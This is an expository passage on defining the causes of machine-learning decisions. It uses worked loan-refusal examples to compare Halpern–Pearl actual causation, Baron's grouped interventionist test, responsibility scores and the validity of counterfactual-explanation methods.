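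Suppose instead that the applicant had recent enquiries and no default, so B = 1 and C = 0. The lender would refuse the applicant with the move and approve them without it. The move therefore counts as a cause if the test allows the other entries to take any values. The enquiries also count, even though the applicant never made any, because they would change the decision for someone with a move and no default.

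The original version of AC2 also makes the move a cause. If B = 1 and C = 0, the lender approves without the move and refuses with it, and there are no intermediate variables to restore. The absence of enquiries is still not a cause, because adding enquiries could never turn a refusal into an approval.

The updated version rules out the move. For the move to count, the outcome has to stay the same when we make only one of the two changes, removing the default but leaving the enquiries as they were. It doesn't, because the applicant then has a move, no enquiries and no default, and the lender approves. The modified version also rules out the move, because it doesn't let us suppose B = 1 or C = 0 at all. The table below gives the results for all three entries.

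| Test | Recent move (A = 1) | No recent enquiries (B = 0) | Past default (C = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woodward, others at any values | cause | cause | cause |
| Woodward, others at actual values | not a cause | not a cause | cause |
| Original AC2 | cause | not a cause | cause |
| Updated AC2 | not a cause | not a cause | cause |
| Modified AC2 | not a cause | not a cause | cause |

The default is a cause in every row. Halpern proves that a variable counts as a cause under all three versions of AC2 if changing it alone, with no further supposition, would have prevented the outcome.

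The choice of test determines which methods pass certification, because a more permissive definition of a cause makes basic certification easier and complete certification harder. The claim that the move caused this applicant's refusal is false if the other entries must keep their actual values, so a method that reports it fails basic certification, which allows no false claims. The same claim is true if the other entries may take any values. A method that reports only the default includes every individual entry that counts as a cause when the others keep their actual values, but it misses two when the others may take any values.

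A worse consequence of the any-values reading is that every input the model ever uses counts as a cause of every output, so the causes are the same for every applicant. A method could work out this list once, print it on every refusal letter, and pass both tests, because it would never report a false cause or miss a real one. The list might help a regulator who wants to know whether the model ever uses race, but it wouldn't tell applicants which inputs made a difference to their own refusals.

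Baron's reading is therefore the right one for explaining single decisions, though it departs from the wording of Woodward's general condition. It also fits how Woodward treats particular events. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Woodward, like Halpern and Pearl, handles the Suzy and Billy case by holding the surrounding circumstances fixed as they actually were.

The updated and modified definitions agree about the prisoner but disagree about Halpern's example of a lamp with three switches. Each switch can be at −1, 0 or 1, and the lamp is on if at least two switches match. Suppose one switch is at 1 and the other two are at −1, so the lamp is on. Under the updated definition, the switch at 1 is also a cause, because if one of the other two had been at 1 as well, moving the first switch to 0 would have turned the lamp off. Under the modified definition, only the two matching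 switches are causes. A method that named the switch at 1 would therefore pass or fail depending on which definition the certifier used.

With numerical inputs, the updated definition can also make the answer depend on values the inputs could have taken but didn't. In another of Halpern's examples, one company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river and a second dumps 60, and 80 is enough to kill the fish. If the first company could only have dumped 100 kilograms or nothing, the second company's 60 kilograms are not a cause. If the first company could also have dumped 50, the second company's 60 are a cause, because 50 kilograms would kill the fish only with the other 60 added. Under the modified definition, only the first company's pollution is a cause in either case. Halpern doesn't regard this result as obviously right, because the law would typically hold that the second company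 contributed.

Halpern and Pearl allow contingencies that didn't happen because the test would otherwise miss some causes. Suppose two arsonists drop lit matches in a forest, and either match would have burned it down. If we hold everything else at its actual value, removing one match makes no difference, so neither match passes the test. But it would be strange to say that neither arsonist had anything to do with the fire. If we may suppose that one match was never lit, the forest burns only if the other is dropped, so the updated definition counts each match as a cause.

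The applicant in the top row of the refusal table is in the same position. Removing only the move or only the enquiries still leaves enough points for a refusal, so neither alone is a cause if everything else keeps its actual value. Each is a cause under the updated definition, but under the modified definition the two together are a cause and each is only part of it.

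## When is the cause one variable, and when is it a group?

The lender in the refusal table refuses anyone with 5 or more risk points, and the applicant in the top row has 6. The default is a single-variable cause of that refusal, while the move and the enquiries are a cause only as a group.

With three entries, there are seven possible sets of entries to change:

| Entries changed | Points left | Outcome | Would changing fewer of them do? |
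|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 2 | approved | no |
| Move | 5 | refused | – |
| Enquiries | 5 | refused | – |
| Default and move | 1 | approved | yes, the default |
| Default and enquiries | 1 | approved | yes, the default |
| Move and enquiries | 4 | approved | no |
| All three | 0 | approved | yes, the default, or the other two |

Five of the seven reverse the refusal, but three of those five change more than they need to. If we remove the default and the move together, the lender approves, but it would have approved with the move still on file. The move is idle in that pair. The only minimal causes are the default by itself and the pair of move and enquiries. (Minimal doesn't mean smallest. The pair is larger than the default, but it has no member to spare.)

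The same entry can be a cause by itself for one applicant and only part of a cause for another. An applicant with a default and a recent move but no enquiries has 5 points and needs to lose only one to reverse the decision, so the default and the move are each single-variable causes. If the applicant also had the enquiries, changing the move alone would no longer reverse the decision. The further an applicant is past the threshold, the fewer entries can reverse the decision on their own.

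Shifting the threshold has the same effect. In *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) trained a model on records from Lending Club, an online lending platform, and simulated a lender that refused anyone whose predicted chance of defaulting was above 23%. One refused applicant would have been approved if either the loan amount or the income had been changed to the average. With a threshold of 20.5%, the applicant would have needed both changes.

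### Grouping the inputs

Baron deals with the two kinds of cause in two set-ups. The first has one test variable for each input, and we change the test variables one at a time. For the top-row applicant, this finds the default but misses the move and the enquiries. If each entry instead counted 1 point and the lender refused anyone with 2 or more, an applicant with all three entries would have to lose two of them to reverse the refusal. No single change would reverse it, so the refusal would have no cause in the first set-up.

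In the second set-up, a test variable can stand for several inputs, and its values are the combinations of those inputs' values. A test variable for the move and the enquiries has four values. Changing it from "yes, yes" to "no, no" while the default stays on file turns the refusal into an approval, so this variable passes the interventionist test.

No input can belong to two test variables in the same grouping. If one variable covered the default and the move, and another covered the move and the enquiries, they could not be changed independently, because both include the move. Finding every group therefore takes several groupings. Three entries allow five: all separate, all together, or one of the three pairs with the remaining entry on its own. Each of the seven sets in the table above is a test variable in at least one of these groupings.

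Baron calls an input part of a cause if it is a cause only in conjunction with other inputs. The move and the enquiries both fit this description, but so does almost every other input.

### Idle members

Suppose again that the file has a fourth entry for renting, which carries no points. A test variable that stands for both the default and the renting passes the test, because removing the default gets the loan approved whether or not the renting entry changes. Renting is not a cause of the refusal on its own, but it is one in conjunction with the default, so by Baron's definition it is part of a cause.

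The same argument works for any model. If a group of inputs passes the test, it still passes after we add any other input, because we can make the same change as before and leave the new input unchanged. So if an output has one cause, every input is a cause or part of one, including inputs that the model ignores.

This would do most harm to the people Baron most wants to help. Baron imagines an applicant called Alex who suspects that his race counted against him. Changing race alone might not reverse the decision, but changing race and income together might, and Baron says that race may then be part of a cause. But if a higher income alone would have reversed the decision, the pair passes even when the model never uses race. Alex could then go to the trouble of contesting the decision on a false ground, relying on a certified explanation.

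Baron probably has minimal groups in mind. The paper gives a sample list of causes for a model with six inputs, in which the first input was a cause on its own, the second and third were parts of one cause, the last three were parts of another, and "there were no other causes". That last statement is false if every group that changes the output counts, because 43 groups would then pass rather than three, including the first input in combination with any of the others. But Baron's procedure for compiling the list is to record the members of every test variable that passes, which would bring in all 43. In a footnote at that step, Baron warns about inputs that depend on each other but does not mention idle members.

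If the default and the renting form a single variable, that variable does make a difference to the decision, so Woodward's condition is not at fault. The mistake is to infer that each member of the group is therefore part of the cause. To say that renting was part of the cause, we need to know that the group would not make a difference to the decision without it.

Halpern and Pearl's third clause, AC3, which keeps the sneeze out of the cause of the fire, supplies this requirement. Fernández-Loría and colleagues build the same idea into their definition of a counterfactual explanation, which is a set of inputs that is both causal and irreducible. Write $C$ for the decision system, $c$ for its actual decision, and $I'(E)$ for the person's data after we replace the values of the inputs in the set $E$. The two conditions are

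$$C(I'(E))\neq c \qquad\text{and}\qquad C(I'(E'))=c\ \text{ for every smaller set } E'\subset E$$

The first says that changing the whole set changes the decision, and the second says that changing only some of it doesn't.

Without the second condition, the results can be odd, as an invented example shows. *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them* (Keane and Smyth, 2020) describes an app that predicts whether a drinker is over the legal limit for driving. Suppose the app predicts that an 80 kg man who drank 6 units in an hour on an empty stomach is over the limit. If he had drunk them over an hour and a half, he would have been under. A woman of the same weight who drank 6.5 units over three hours with a full meal would also have been under, so her details are a valid counterfactual that changes four inputs. If all four were parts of the cause, the man would be over the limit partly because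 he drank 6 units instead of 6.5.

### Which values may an input take?

An irreducible set is not always a minimal cause by the interventionist test, because Fernández-Loría and colleagues choose the replacement values in advance, often using the average. The interventionist test lets an input take any possible value, so one member of the set may count as a cause by itself.

One of their refused applicants had asked for $28,000. Replacing the applicant's details with averages gave six explanations for the refusal. Reducing the loan amount was enough by itself to get the loan approved. The other five explanations were groups of variables, and all of them included income. Raising income by $9,065 to the average worked only if something else changed too, such as a short credit history. The researchers then replaced income with the amount they would expect for an approved applicant whose other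 details were the same. This was $32,568 above the actual figure, and it was enough by itself to get the loan approved. Income was therefore a single-variable cause, and none of the five groups was minimal by the interventionist test.

Their model is a logistic regression, which bases its prediction on a weighted sum of the inputs. If the inputs could take any value, however extreme, any input with a nonzero weight could push the sum past the threshold on its own. Every input the model used would then be a single-variable cause, and there would be no minimal groups. Groups arise in these models because the inputs have limits. For example, a default is either on file or not, and a credit history can't be longer than a person's life. Anyone who says that two inputs were a cause only together should therefore say what values they allowed each input to take.

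When the replacement values are fixed, a larger set can also fail the test where a smaller one passes. In a three-input example from the same paper, changing either the first or the third input alone reverses the decision, but changing both restores it. The search algorithm that Fernández-Loría and colleagues use therefore checks every subset of a set it has found. With Baron's test variables, a larger set can't fail where a smaller one passes, because the options for changing a pair always include leaving one member as it was. So with these variables, we can show that a group is minimal by dropping each member in turn and checking that the remaining group fails the test.

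### Minimal causes and actual causes

Baron's approach gives the same causes as the modified version of Halpern and Pearl's definition if we require groups to be minimal, the inputs don't affect each other, and the output has only two possible values.

AC1 is automatic, because we start from the actual input and the actual output.

AC2, in its modified version, lets us freeze other variables at their actual values. The only other variables are the remaining inputs and the output. Freezing the output would guarantee the outcome, so it never helps. Freezing the remaining inputs changes nothing, because they stay at their actual values anyway. Write $S$ for the group, $R$ for the remaining inputs, and a star for actual values. The clause comes down to

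$$f(x'_S,\,x^*_R)\neq f(x^*_S,\,x^*_R)\ \text{ for some } x'_S$$

which is the interventionist test for a group.

AC3 then rules out any group with a smaller part that also passes the first two clauses. So a group satisfies all three clauses exactly when it is a minimal cause. The two minimal causes in the table are therefore the actual causes of the top-row applicant's refusal under the modified definition.

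Halpern compares the modified definition with the two older versions on a forest fire, with lightning in place of the second arsonist. If the fire needed both the lightning and the match, all three versions count each as a cause, since removing either would have prevented the fire. If either was enough, as with the two arsonists, the older versions still count each as a cause, but the modified version counts only the two together as a cause.

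Halpern sees merit in both answers. The older versions agree with ordinary speech, in which the lightning and the match were both causes. But they list the same causes for a fire that needed both and a fire that needed only one, and that difference matters to anyone who wants to prevent the next fire. The modified version distinguishes the two cases, but under it, what people usually call a cause is often only part of one.

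Translating between the two ways of speaking is easy in one direction. Halpern's Theorem 2.3 says that if something is part of a cause under the modified definition, it is a cause under both older ones. (Halpern's "part" includes a cause with only one member.) With independent inputs, the proof is short. If we change every member of a minimal group except one, the outcome must stay the same, because otherwise the members we changed would have been a smaller cause. If we then change the last member as well, the outcome changes. So with the other members changed, the outcome depends on the last one, as the older definitions require. The updated definition also requires the outcome to stay the same if we change only some of the other members, and it does, for the same reason.

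If the top-row applicant had no recent enquiries, they would have 5 points and the lender would still refuse them, but without the move they would have 4 and be approved.

The translation doesn't work in the other direction. In Halpern's example of the lamp with three switches, the updated definition counts the odd switch as a cause, though it belongs to no minimal group. So it is fairly safe to tell an applicant that the move was part of a cause, provided the group is minimal. That is true under the modified definition, and the move is a cause under the other two. Saying that the move was a cause by itself is riskier, because whether it was depends on the definition.

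Under the updated definition, the cause of a model's output is always a single input if nothing else affects the inputs. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) proves this for any variables that no other variable can influence. A group can be a cause under this definition only where such influence exists. In Halpern's example, two people, A and B, vote for the same candidate, and two scanners record B's vote. The candidate wins if A votes for them or if both scanners show B's vote. A can also tamper with the scanners, and would set both to zero if A were not voting for the candidate.

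The two scanner readings together are a cause of the win, but neither is a cause alone. The first reading could matter only if A had not voted for the candidate. But A would then have wiped the second scanner, and the candidate would have lost even with the first reading intact. The updated version requires the candidate to still win under that supposition, so the first reading alone is not a cause.

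### Redundancy inside a model

Adding variables for what happens between input and output can turn a group cause into a single cause. In the forest fire example, where either lightning or the match was enough, Halpern adds a variable for the match starting the fire without any lightning. This variable is false, because there was lightning. If we hold it at false and take away the lightning, there is no fire, so lightning is now a cause by itself and the match is not part of any cause. Halpern defends this result by arguing that anyone who adds such a variable must care whether the fire came about through lightning.

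Researchers face the same difficulty when they try to find which components inside a neural network produced an output. A common test is to switch off one component and see whether the output changes. If two components are active and either is enough to produce the output, switching off just one changes nothing, so the researcher misses both, as with the move and the enquiries in Baron's first set-up. Switching off both together would reveal them. A backup component that stays quiet until another one fails is different. It resembles Billy's rock, which would have hit the bottle if Suzy's hadn't. A researcher can hold the backup at its actual, quiet level while switching off the main component. The output then changes, so under the modified definition the main component is a cause by itself. If the output stays the same when only one component is switched off, that result is consistent with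 either case, and also with the component being idle.

### Responsibility

The default can reverse the refusal alone, while the move needs the help of one other entry. Bertossi (2026), in *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations*, applies a measure of this difference to the inputs of a classifier. Hana Chockler and Halpern introduced the measure, which they call responsibility:

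$$\text{responsibility}=\frac{1}{1+k}$$

Here $k$ is the size of the smallest set of other inputs we must change before changing this one changes the output. Those other changes must not change the output by themselves. If no such set exists, the input's responsibility is zero. In Bertossi's example, changing one yes/no input reverses the label by itself, so that input scores 1. Changing another reverses the label only after two other inputs have changed, so it scores 1/3. The entries in the top-row applicant's file, with renting added, have these responsibilities:

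| Entry | Modified definition | Updated definition | $k$ | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past default | cause | cause | 0 | 1 |
| Recent move | part of a cause | cause | 1 | 1/2 |
| Recent enquiries | part of a cause | cause | 1 | 1/2 |
| Renting | neither | not a cause | none | 0 |

These numbers add up to 2, so they are not shares of the blame. They also aren't proportional to the points. If the default counted 40 points instead of 4, its responsibility would still be 1, but the responsibility of the move and the enquiries would fall to zero, because removing them would still leave the applicant with 40 points.

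Responsibility is more informative when groups are large. In an example Halpern takes from Livengood, a candidate wins an election by 17 votes to 2. No single voter could have changed the result, but any eight of the winner's supporters could have by voting for the other side. Each of the 17 therefore has a responsibility of 1/8. For the applicant who wanted $28,000, with averages as the replacement values, the loan amount scores 1. Income and credit history each score 1/2, and revolving credit balance scores 1/3 because it appears only in a group of three.

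In these examples, $k+1$ is the size of the smallest minimal group that contains the input. Bertossi proves a matching result about fault diagnosis, where a minimal diagnosis is a minimal set of components whose failure would explain a machine's behavior. A component is an actual cause, with certain others as its minimal helpers, exactly when it and those others form a minimal diagnosis. The proof covers systems in which adding a component to a diagnosis always gives another diagnosis.

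Some decision rules work differently. The second lender from the previous section refused anyone with a default or with both a move and enquiries, and its applicant had a default and a move. The rule in Bertossi's classifier example gives the move a responsibility of 1/3, because the move makes a difference once we add enquiries and remove the default. But the move belongs to no minimal cause, since removing the default alone reverses the refusal. A certifier who uses the modified definition should compute responsibility from minimal groups only, which gives the move a responsibility of zero.

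### How often is one input enough?

Baron introduces groups partly because counterfactuals that change a single input tend to be "extremely rare", and many change 20 or more. The source for this is Keane and Smyth, who compared cases on opposite sides of a decision in 20 standard datasets and counted how many features differed. Pairs that differed in one feature made up 0% of the total, after rounding, in every dataset, and pairs that differed in two never made up more than 1.5%. In a German credit dataset with about 177,000 pairs, 99.9% differed in more than four features.

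But these are pairs of people already on record. *A Few Good Counterfactuals* (Smyth and Keane, 2021) calls the good ones "native" counterfactuals, as opposed to the synthetic ones that a method makes by altering an input. Two strangers seldom have exactly the same age, savings and debts but different incomes. Keane and Smyth also tried treating values within 1% of each other as equal, and pairs with at most two differences typically remained very rare. The interventionist test, however, needs only one person's file, with one entry changed and the model run again.

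Counts of altered inputs look quite different. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) compares several methods on the same datasets, including the original search by Wachter and colleagues and the diversity-seeking method of Mothilal and colleagues. The average number of inputs that each changed was:

| Dataset | Mothilal and colleagues' method | Wachter and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
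| Shuttle | 1.09 | 6.42 |
| Texture | 1.14 | 36.91 |
| Ionosphere | 2.23 | 29.91 |
| Sonar | 2.65 | 59.38 |
| Divorce | 11.74 | 46.67 |

A valid counterfactual must change at least one input, so an average of 1.09 changes over 200 shuttle cases means that at least nine in ten cases changed exactly one input. Each of those inputs is a single-variable cause. *Enhancing Metabolic Syndrome Prediction with Hybrid Data Balancing and Counterfactuals* (2025) reports that moving a patient from high to low predicted risk took changing, on average, about two of roughly a dozen inputs.

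The sonar data have 60 inputs, and the method of Wachter and colleagues changed nearly all of them, while the other method changed two or three. So the number of changes in a counterfactual depends on how the method searches, and it can be far larger than the number needed to change the decision. Even a counterfactual with two changes doesn't show that two were necessary, because a search may return two small changes when one large change would have been enough. Single-variable causes must therefore be at least as common as single-change counterfactuals, and may be a good deal more common. Given the divorce data, we shouldn't assume that one input is always enough, but it is wrong to call single-variable causes "extremely rare" in several of these datasets.

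## Do counterfactual methods pass the basic test?

Baron argues that counterfactual methods pass the basic test, as long as a group of inputs can count as a cause. In Baron's example, a bank's model receives an applicant's income, savings, age, address, marital status and debts, and turns her down. A counterfactual method then gives the applicant, Sara, a list of the smallest changes that would have led to an approval. In Baron's first version of the list, each counterfactual changes only one input, either her income, her savings or her age. Baron calls the changed inputs "highlighted" and takes the method to report them as causes.

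All three pass the interventionist test. If we change Sara's income to the listed value and nothing else in her file, the model approves her, which is all the test requires.

In Baron's second version, every counterfactual changes two inputs. One changes Sara's income and marital status, another her savings and debts, and a third her age and address. If each highlighted input has to be a cause alone, the method can't guarantee anything here, because changing two inputs together can change the output even if changing either alone would not. The move and the enquiries on the top-row applicant's file are such a pair, and a method that reported them as two separate causes would fail.

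Baron therefore uses the set-up with grouped inputs, which puts income and marital status into one variable, savings and debts into a second, and age and address into a third. Changing the first variable to the listed values, while the other two stay fixed, gets Sara her loan. So her income and marital status together are a cause, and so is each of the other two pairs. The same argument applies to a counterfactual that alters twenty inputs, since one variable can stand for all twenty.

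The general proof is short. Let $x^*$ be the actual input and $x'$ a valid counterfactual. Write $S$ for the inputs on which they differ and $R$ for the rest. Because the two agree on $R$,

$$f(x'_S,\,x^*_R)=f(x')\neq f(x^*)$$

and this is the interventionist test for the group $S$. (With more than two possible outputs, $x'$ must give the particular alternative that the person asked about.) The proof uses no fact about the method except that its counterfactual is valid.

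Baron claims only that the method reveals at least one cause, made up of at least one input, under at least one way of grouping the inputs. The last qualification matters when counterfactuals share an input. Sara's three pairs fit into one grouping, but if income appeared in two of them, we would need two groupings. The causal claims about both pairs would still be true, each relative to a different set of variables.

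### Is the pass trivial?

The obvious objection is that we choose the grouping after seeing the counterfactual. We call whatever inputs the method changed a variable, then test whether changing that variable changes the output, which we already know it does. Once groups are allowed, a method can pass the basic test just by returning valid counterfactuals.

By Baron's argument, even a deliberately useless method passes the basic test. Such a method could take one approved applicant, say a homeowner with no default, no recent move and no enquiries, and give this person's details to everyone the lender refuses. An applicant from the top row who rents would learn, correctly, that the lender would have approved them if they had owned their home and had no default, recent move or enquiries. The method never searches for anything, and it works on any model for which we have one approved input.

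The claim about the group is true even if we chose the group after seeing the results, so the complaint is only that the pass is uninformative. An ordinary trained model gives the same output every time it receives the same input, so the results we used to choose the group were not due to luck. In medical trials, by contrast, choosing a group after seeing the results is a well-known mistake, because if researchers compare enough subgroups of patients, a useless drug will seem to help one of them by luck.

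Baron can reasonably reply that validity is uninformative only to someone who has already run the model. Running it on a changed input is an experiment, which answers Chou and colleagues' worry about spurious correlations. In such an experiment, changing the renting entry alone would never get an applicant approved. A regulator with access to the model can also repeat the experiment, which is impossible when testing most causal claims about a single event.

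This evidence can be causal even though the model itself learned from correlations. In *From What Ifs to Insights*, Shmueli, Martens and colleagues (2025) compare counterfactuals in explainable AI with those that statisticians use to estimate the effects of treatments. They classify the first kind as based on correlation and the second as causal, but they also write that a counterfactual explanation describes "what causes the model" to make its prediction. The two statements are compatible. In one of their examples, a model rejects a job applicant but would have offered an interview if the CV had listed Python and AI. The model may have learned this from a correlation in past hiring data that has nothing to do with who does the job well, but it still responds to those words.

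So a method that returns only valid counterfactuals passes the basic test if we treat its output as a claim about the whole set of changes. "Changing your income and marital status together would have changed the decision" is genuine causal information. But either could be an idle member of the set, like renting, so we can't infer, as Baron does, that each was part of a cause. A certificate based on validity should therefore cover only the claim about the set. This is a serious restriction, because few people would read an explanation so narrowly. If Sara learns that a different income and marital status would have got her the loan, she will probably conclude that her marital status counted against her.

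### Adversarial examples

Some valid counterfactuals are uninformative for another reason. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, to change the model's output. For example, slightly shifting the brightness of thousands of pixels might make a model label a photograph of a cat as a dog. The altered photograph is a valid counterfactual, so by the proof above the altered pixels are a group cause of the label "cat".

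Adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations can come from the same kind of search. *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 counterfactual methods, one of which, CADEX, explicitly searches for "constrained adversarial examples". Among the methods tested for explaining single classifications, CADEX found the closest counterfactuals, but these tended to be less realistic, in that few cases in the data resembled them.

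Adversarial examples should pass the basic test, even though learning that thousands of pixels could each have been a shade brighter doesn't help anyone understand why a model classified an image as a cat. They give true information about the model, which is useful to an engineer who needs to know how fragile it is. A method can screen out many adversarial examples by requiring realistic counterfactuals, but that requirement is about what helps people, not what caused the output. It can also hide information people need. For example, an applicant has good reason to complain if a tiny, unrealistic change to their postcode would have reversed a refusal.

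### Weak and sceptical validity

Amgoud and Cooper give a more formal account of what counterfactual methods can guarantee. They state nine axioms, which are properties a method might have, and work out which of them a method can satisfy together. Three of the axioms are kinds of validity. Suppose $x$ is the actual input and the explanation $E$ is a set of values for some of the input variables.

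- **Weak validity:** if we overwrite $x$ with the values in $E$, the output changes. This is validity in the ordinary sense.
- **Strong validity:** any input that contains the values in $E$ gets a different output from $x$, whatever its other values are.
- **Sceptical validity:** here $E$ consists of values that $x$ actually has, and changing all of them changes the output, whatever the new values are.

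The toy model that picks an outing illustrates the difference between weak and sceptical validity. It picks the beach on hot days, the mountain on mild days if the friend likes climbing or on freezing days if the friend likes skiing, and the cinema otherwise. On a freezing day with a friend who likes reading, it picks the cinema. Hot weather would have changed this to the beach, so "hot" is a weakly valid explanation. The freezing temperature is not a sceptically valid one, because the model would still have picked the cinema in mild weather.

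The interventionist test matches weak validity. Temperature counts as a cause of the choice of cinema because some other temperature would have changed the choice; not every other temperature has to. A single yes/no input has only one other value, so the distinction disappears, which is why it didn't come up with the refusal table.

No part of the freezing-and-reading input is sceptically valid. Changing the friend's preference to skiing gives the mountain, but changing it to climbing still gives the cinema. Changing both inputs to hot and climbing gives the beach, but changing them to mild and skiing still gives the cinema. A method that reported only sceptically valid explanations would report none for this outing.

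This example illustrates one of Amgoud and Cooper's impossibility results: no method can always give an explanation, build it only from the input's actual values, and satisfy sceptical validity. They also show that no method can always give an explanation, use only new values, and satisfy strong validity. For example, suppose a model refuses people whenever two yes/no entries match, and an applicant has "yes" for both. Changing the first entry to "no" gets the applicant approved, but only while the second stays at "yes". If both change, they match again and the applicant is refused. So no new value or pair of new values guarantees approval regardless of the rest of the file.

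If a lender's model approves anyone at all, the lender can therefore promise every refused applicant a change that would have reversed the decision. This guarantee is possible only because the interventionist test requires just one such change. The lender can't promise that every application contains an entry for which any change would have reversed the decision.

Amgoud and Cooper find that nearly all existing methods, including the original search by Wachter and colleagues, belong to one family, whose explanations they call credulous sufficient reasons. Each is a set of new values that changes the output in at least one case, namely when everything else stays the same. They prove that a method satisfies weak validity and uses only new values if and only if every explanation it returns is a credulous sufficient reason. This is close to a formal version of Baron's result, and the same complaint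 applies, because the useless method also belongs to the family.

Their comparison of the families also lists these methods as satisfying sceptical validity, but they satisfy it only vacuously. The axiom is about changing values that the input already has, and a credulous sufficient reason contains none of those, so there is nothing to check.

Weak and sceptical validity both allow idle members. On a hot day with a friend who likes climbing, the heat is a sceptically valid explanation of the choice of beach, but so is the heat together with the climbing, even though the friend's preference makes no difference. A further axiom, coreness, rules out the second explanation because it allows only values shared by every input with the same output. Every beach day is hot, but the friend doesn't always like climbing. Amgoud and Cooper prove, however, that no method can satisfy coreness and always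 give a non-empty explanation. For example, the inputs for which the model chooses the cinema share no values, because they include both mild and freezing days and all three of the friend's preferences. Existing methods don't satisfy coreness, because they report new values. Amgoud and Cooper treat minimality as a separate property that can help to select reasonable explanations within a family.

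### What would a stricter test require?

A certifier could require every reported set to be a minimal cause, so that an applicant could trust each item on the list, but minimality can take far more computation to check than validity. Validity takes a single run of the model. To establish minimality, the certifier would have to show that no smaller part of the set could change the output, whatever values its members took. A reported set of 20 yes/no inputs has 1,048,576 combinations of values, and all of them except the actual input and the counterfactual would need checking. With incomes and ages, there may be too many combinations to list.

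A faster check takes only 20 runs. We restore each changed input to its actual value in turn, leave the other changes in place, and see whether the output switches back. If it doesn't, we flag that input, and the set is larger than it needs to be. This check would expose the useless method immediately. For the top-row applicant who rents, it would flag the renting entry, since restoring it makes no difference. It would also flag the default, because an applicant with a default and nothing else has 4 points and the lender approves them. So a flag shows that the set is too large, but the flagged input may still be a cause.

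If a counterfactual really is the closest one, and the distance grows with every extra change, it automatically passes the check that takes less computation. If it failed, we could restore one changed input to its original value, keep the approval, and have a valid counterfactual that was even closer. For the same reason, the closest counterfactual never changes an input that the model ignores.

Even the closest counterfactual may not be a minimal cause. Suppose a lender approves anyone whose income and savings total at least £50,000, and an applicant has an income of £30,000 and savings of £10,000. A search that minimises the sum of squared changes, measured in thousands, will raise each by £5,000, because $5^2+5^2=50$ is less than $10^2=100$. With only one of these changes, the applicant would still be refused. But raising either input alone by £10,000 would also reverse the refusal, so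 the pair isn't minimal. This does little harm, because both inputs are single-variable causes. It is more damaging when the set includes an input that belongs to no minimal cause, like the renting entry.

An optimiser that stops early can return changes to features the model ignores. Wachter and colleagues start their search from random points. If the file includes shoe size and the model ignores it, the search starts with a random shoe size. Shoe size doesn't affect the term that measures the output, so only the distance term pulls it back towards its actual value. Each time the search raises $\lambda$, that pull becomes weaker relative to the output term. If the search stops as soon as the output is close enough, the shoe size may still be wrong, and the explanation will list it as a change.

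A different kind of search can guarantee that the final set of inputs is minimal. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* describes one that starts with every input free to change and tries to lock the inputs at their actual values, one at a time. At each step, a solver checks whether changing the inputs that are still free could change the output. If so, the newly locked input stays locked. If not, the search frees it again and adds it to the final set.

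For the top-row applicant, we might lock the default first. Removing the move and the enquiries would still get the applicant approved, so we keep the default locked. If we then lock the move as well, only the enquiries are free, and removing them leaves 5 points. The lender still refuses, so we release the move. Locking the enquiries fails in the same way. The search ends with the move and the enquiries, which together are a minimal cause. If we had tried locking the move first, then the enquiries and then the default, the search would have ended with the default alone.

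The solver has to account for every possible value at once, so it needs the whole model, not just the ability to run it. The paper's experiments used collections of decision trees and small neural networks with at most 1,121 parameters. The search finished for all 3,755 predictions, typically in less than a second. A network with millions of weights would be much harder to handle.

The same experiments compared these minimal sets with the results of three ordinary counterfactual methods. One of them, Growing Spheres, tries random inputs at increasing distances from the original until one changes the model's output.

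| Method | Type of model | Valid, out of 3,755 | Average inputs changed | Average size of the minimal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mothilal and colleagues | trees | 3,754 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Mothilal and colleagues | networks | 3,755 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Growing Spheres | trees | 3,755 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Growing Spheres | networks | 3,692 | 9.8 | 1.9 |
| Wachter and colleagues | trees | 3,461 | 20.6 | 2.0 |
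| Wachter and colleagues | networks | 3,357 | 20.1 | 2.0 |

The method of Wachter and colleagues changed about ten times as many inputs as the minimal sets contained. The extra changes may still have helped to change the output, since many small changes together can have the same effect as one large one. But an applicant shown twenty changed inputs would have no good reason to think that all of them were parts of the cause.

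Mothilal and colleagues' method did much better. In about 13% of cases for the trees and 20% for the networks, it changed fewer inputs than the minimal set contained. This is possible because a minimal set isn't necessarily the smallest one.

### How often are the counterfactuals valid?

Baron uses "counterfactual" to mean a change that flips the output, so every counterfactual in Baron's argument is valid by definition. In practice, search methods sometimes return changes that don't flip the output. In the table above, the method of Wachter and colleagues found no valid counterfactual for 8% of the trees' predictions and 11% of the networks'.

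Failure rates depend heavily on the set-up. *FCA-Guided Counterfactual Explanations for Multi-Modal Breast Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) reports a test on 60 cases in which Wachter and colleagues' method failed once and Mothilal and colleagues' method was valid a third of the time, the reverse of their order in the table. In *FCx* (2026), a random-search version of Mothilal and colleagues' method scored 55% in one test and 93% in another. Wachter and colleagues' method scored 75% on a lending dataset in *Tabular Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2025).

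Furman and colleagues tried to remove this variation by running every method on the same datasets, with the same models and data preparation. Most of the methods that explain single decisions were then valid every time. The clearest failure was AReS, which looks for one fixed change to suit a whole population. On census data about income, its changes worked for only 17% of people. The refusal table suggests why it is hard to find one change that works for everyone. Removing the enquiries works for an applicant with a default and enquiries, who has 5 points, but not for someone in the top row, who would still have 5 points.

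An invalid counterfactual is a false statement about the model, but it can still point to a real cause. If a lender tells a rejected applicant that an income of £40,000 would have been enough, when they needed £45,000, the statement is false, but income is still a cause of the refusal. In other cases the highlighted input may not be a cause, and the applicant cannot tell which kind of case theirs is.

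Invalid counterfactuals can also make a method look better than it is. In the breast cancer test, the method of Mothilal and colleagues scored better on average closeness than the paper's own method, because its invalid counterfactuals barely differed from the original input. When the researchers multiplied closeness by the share of valid counterfactuals, the Mothilal method's score fell from 0.917 to 0.305. A lender that chose a method by closeness alone could end up with one that often fails.

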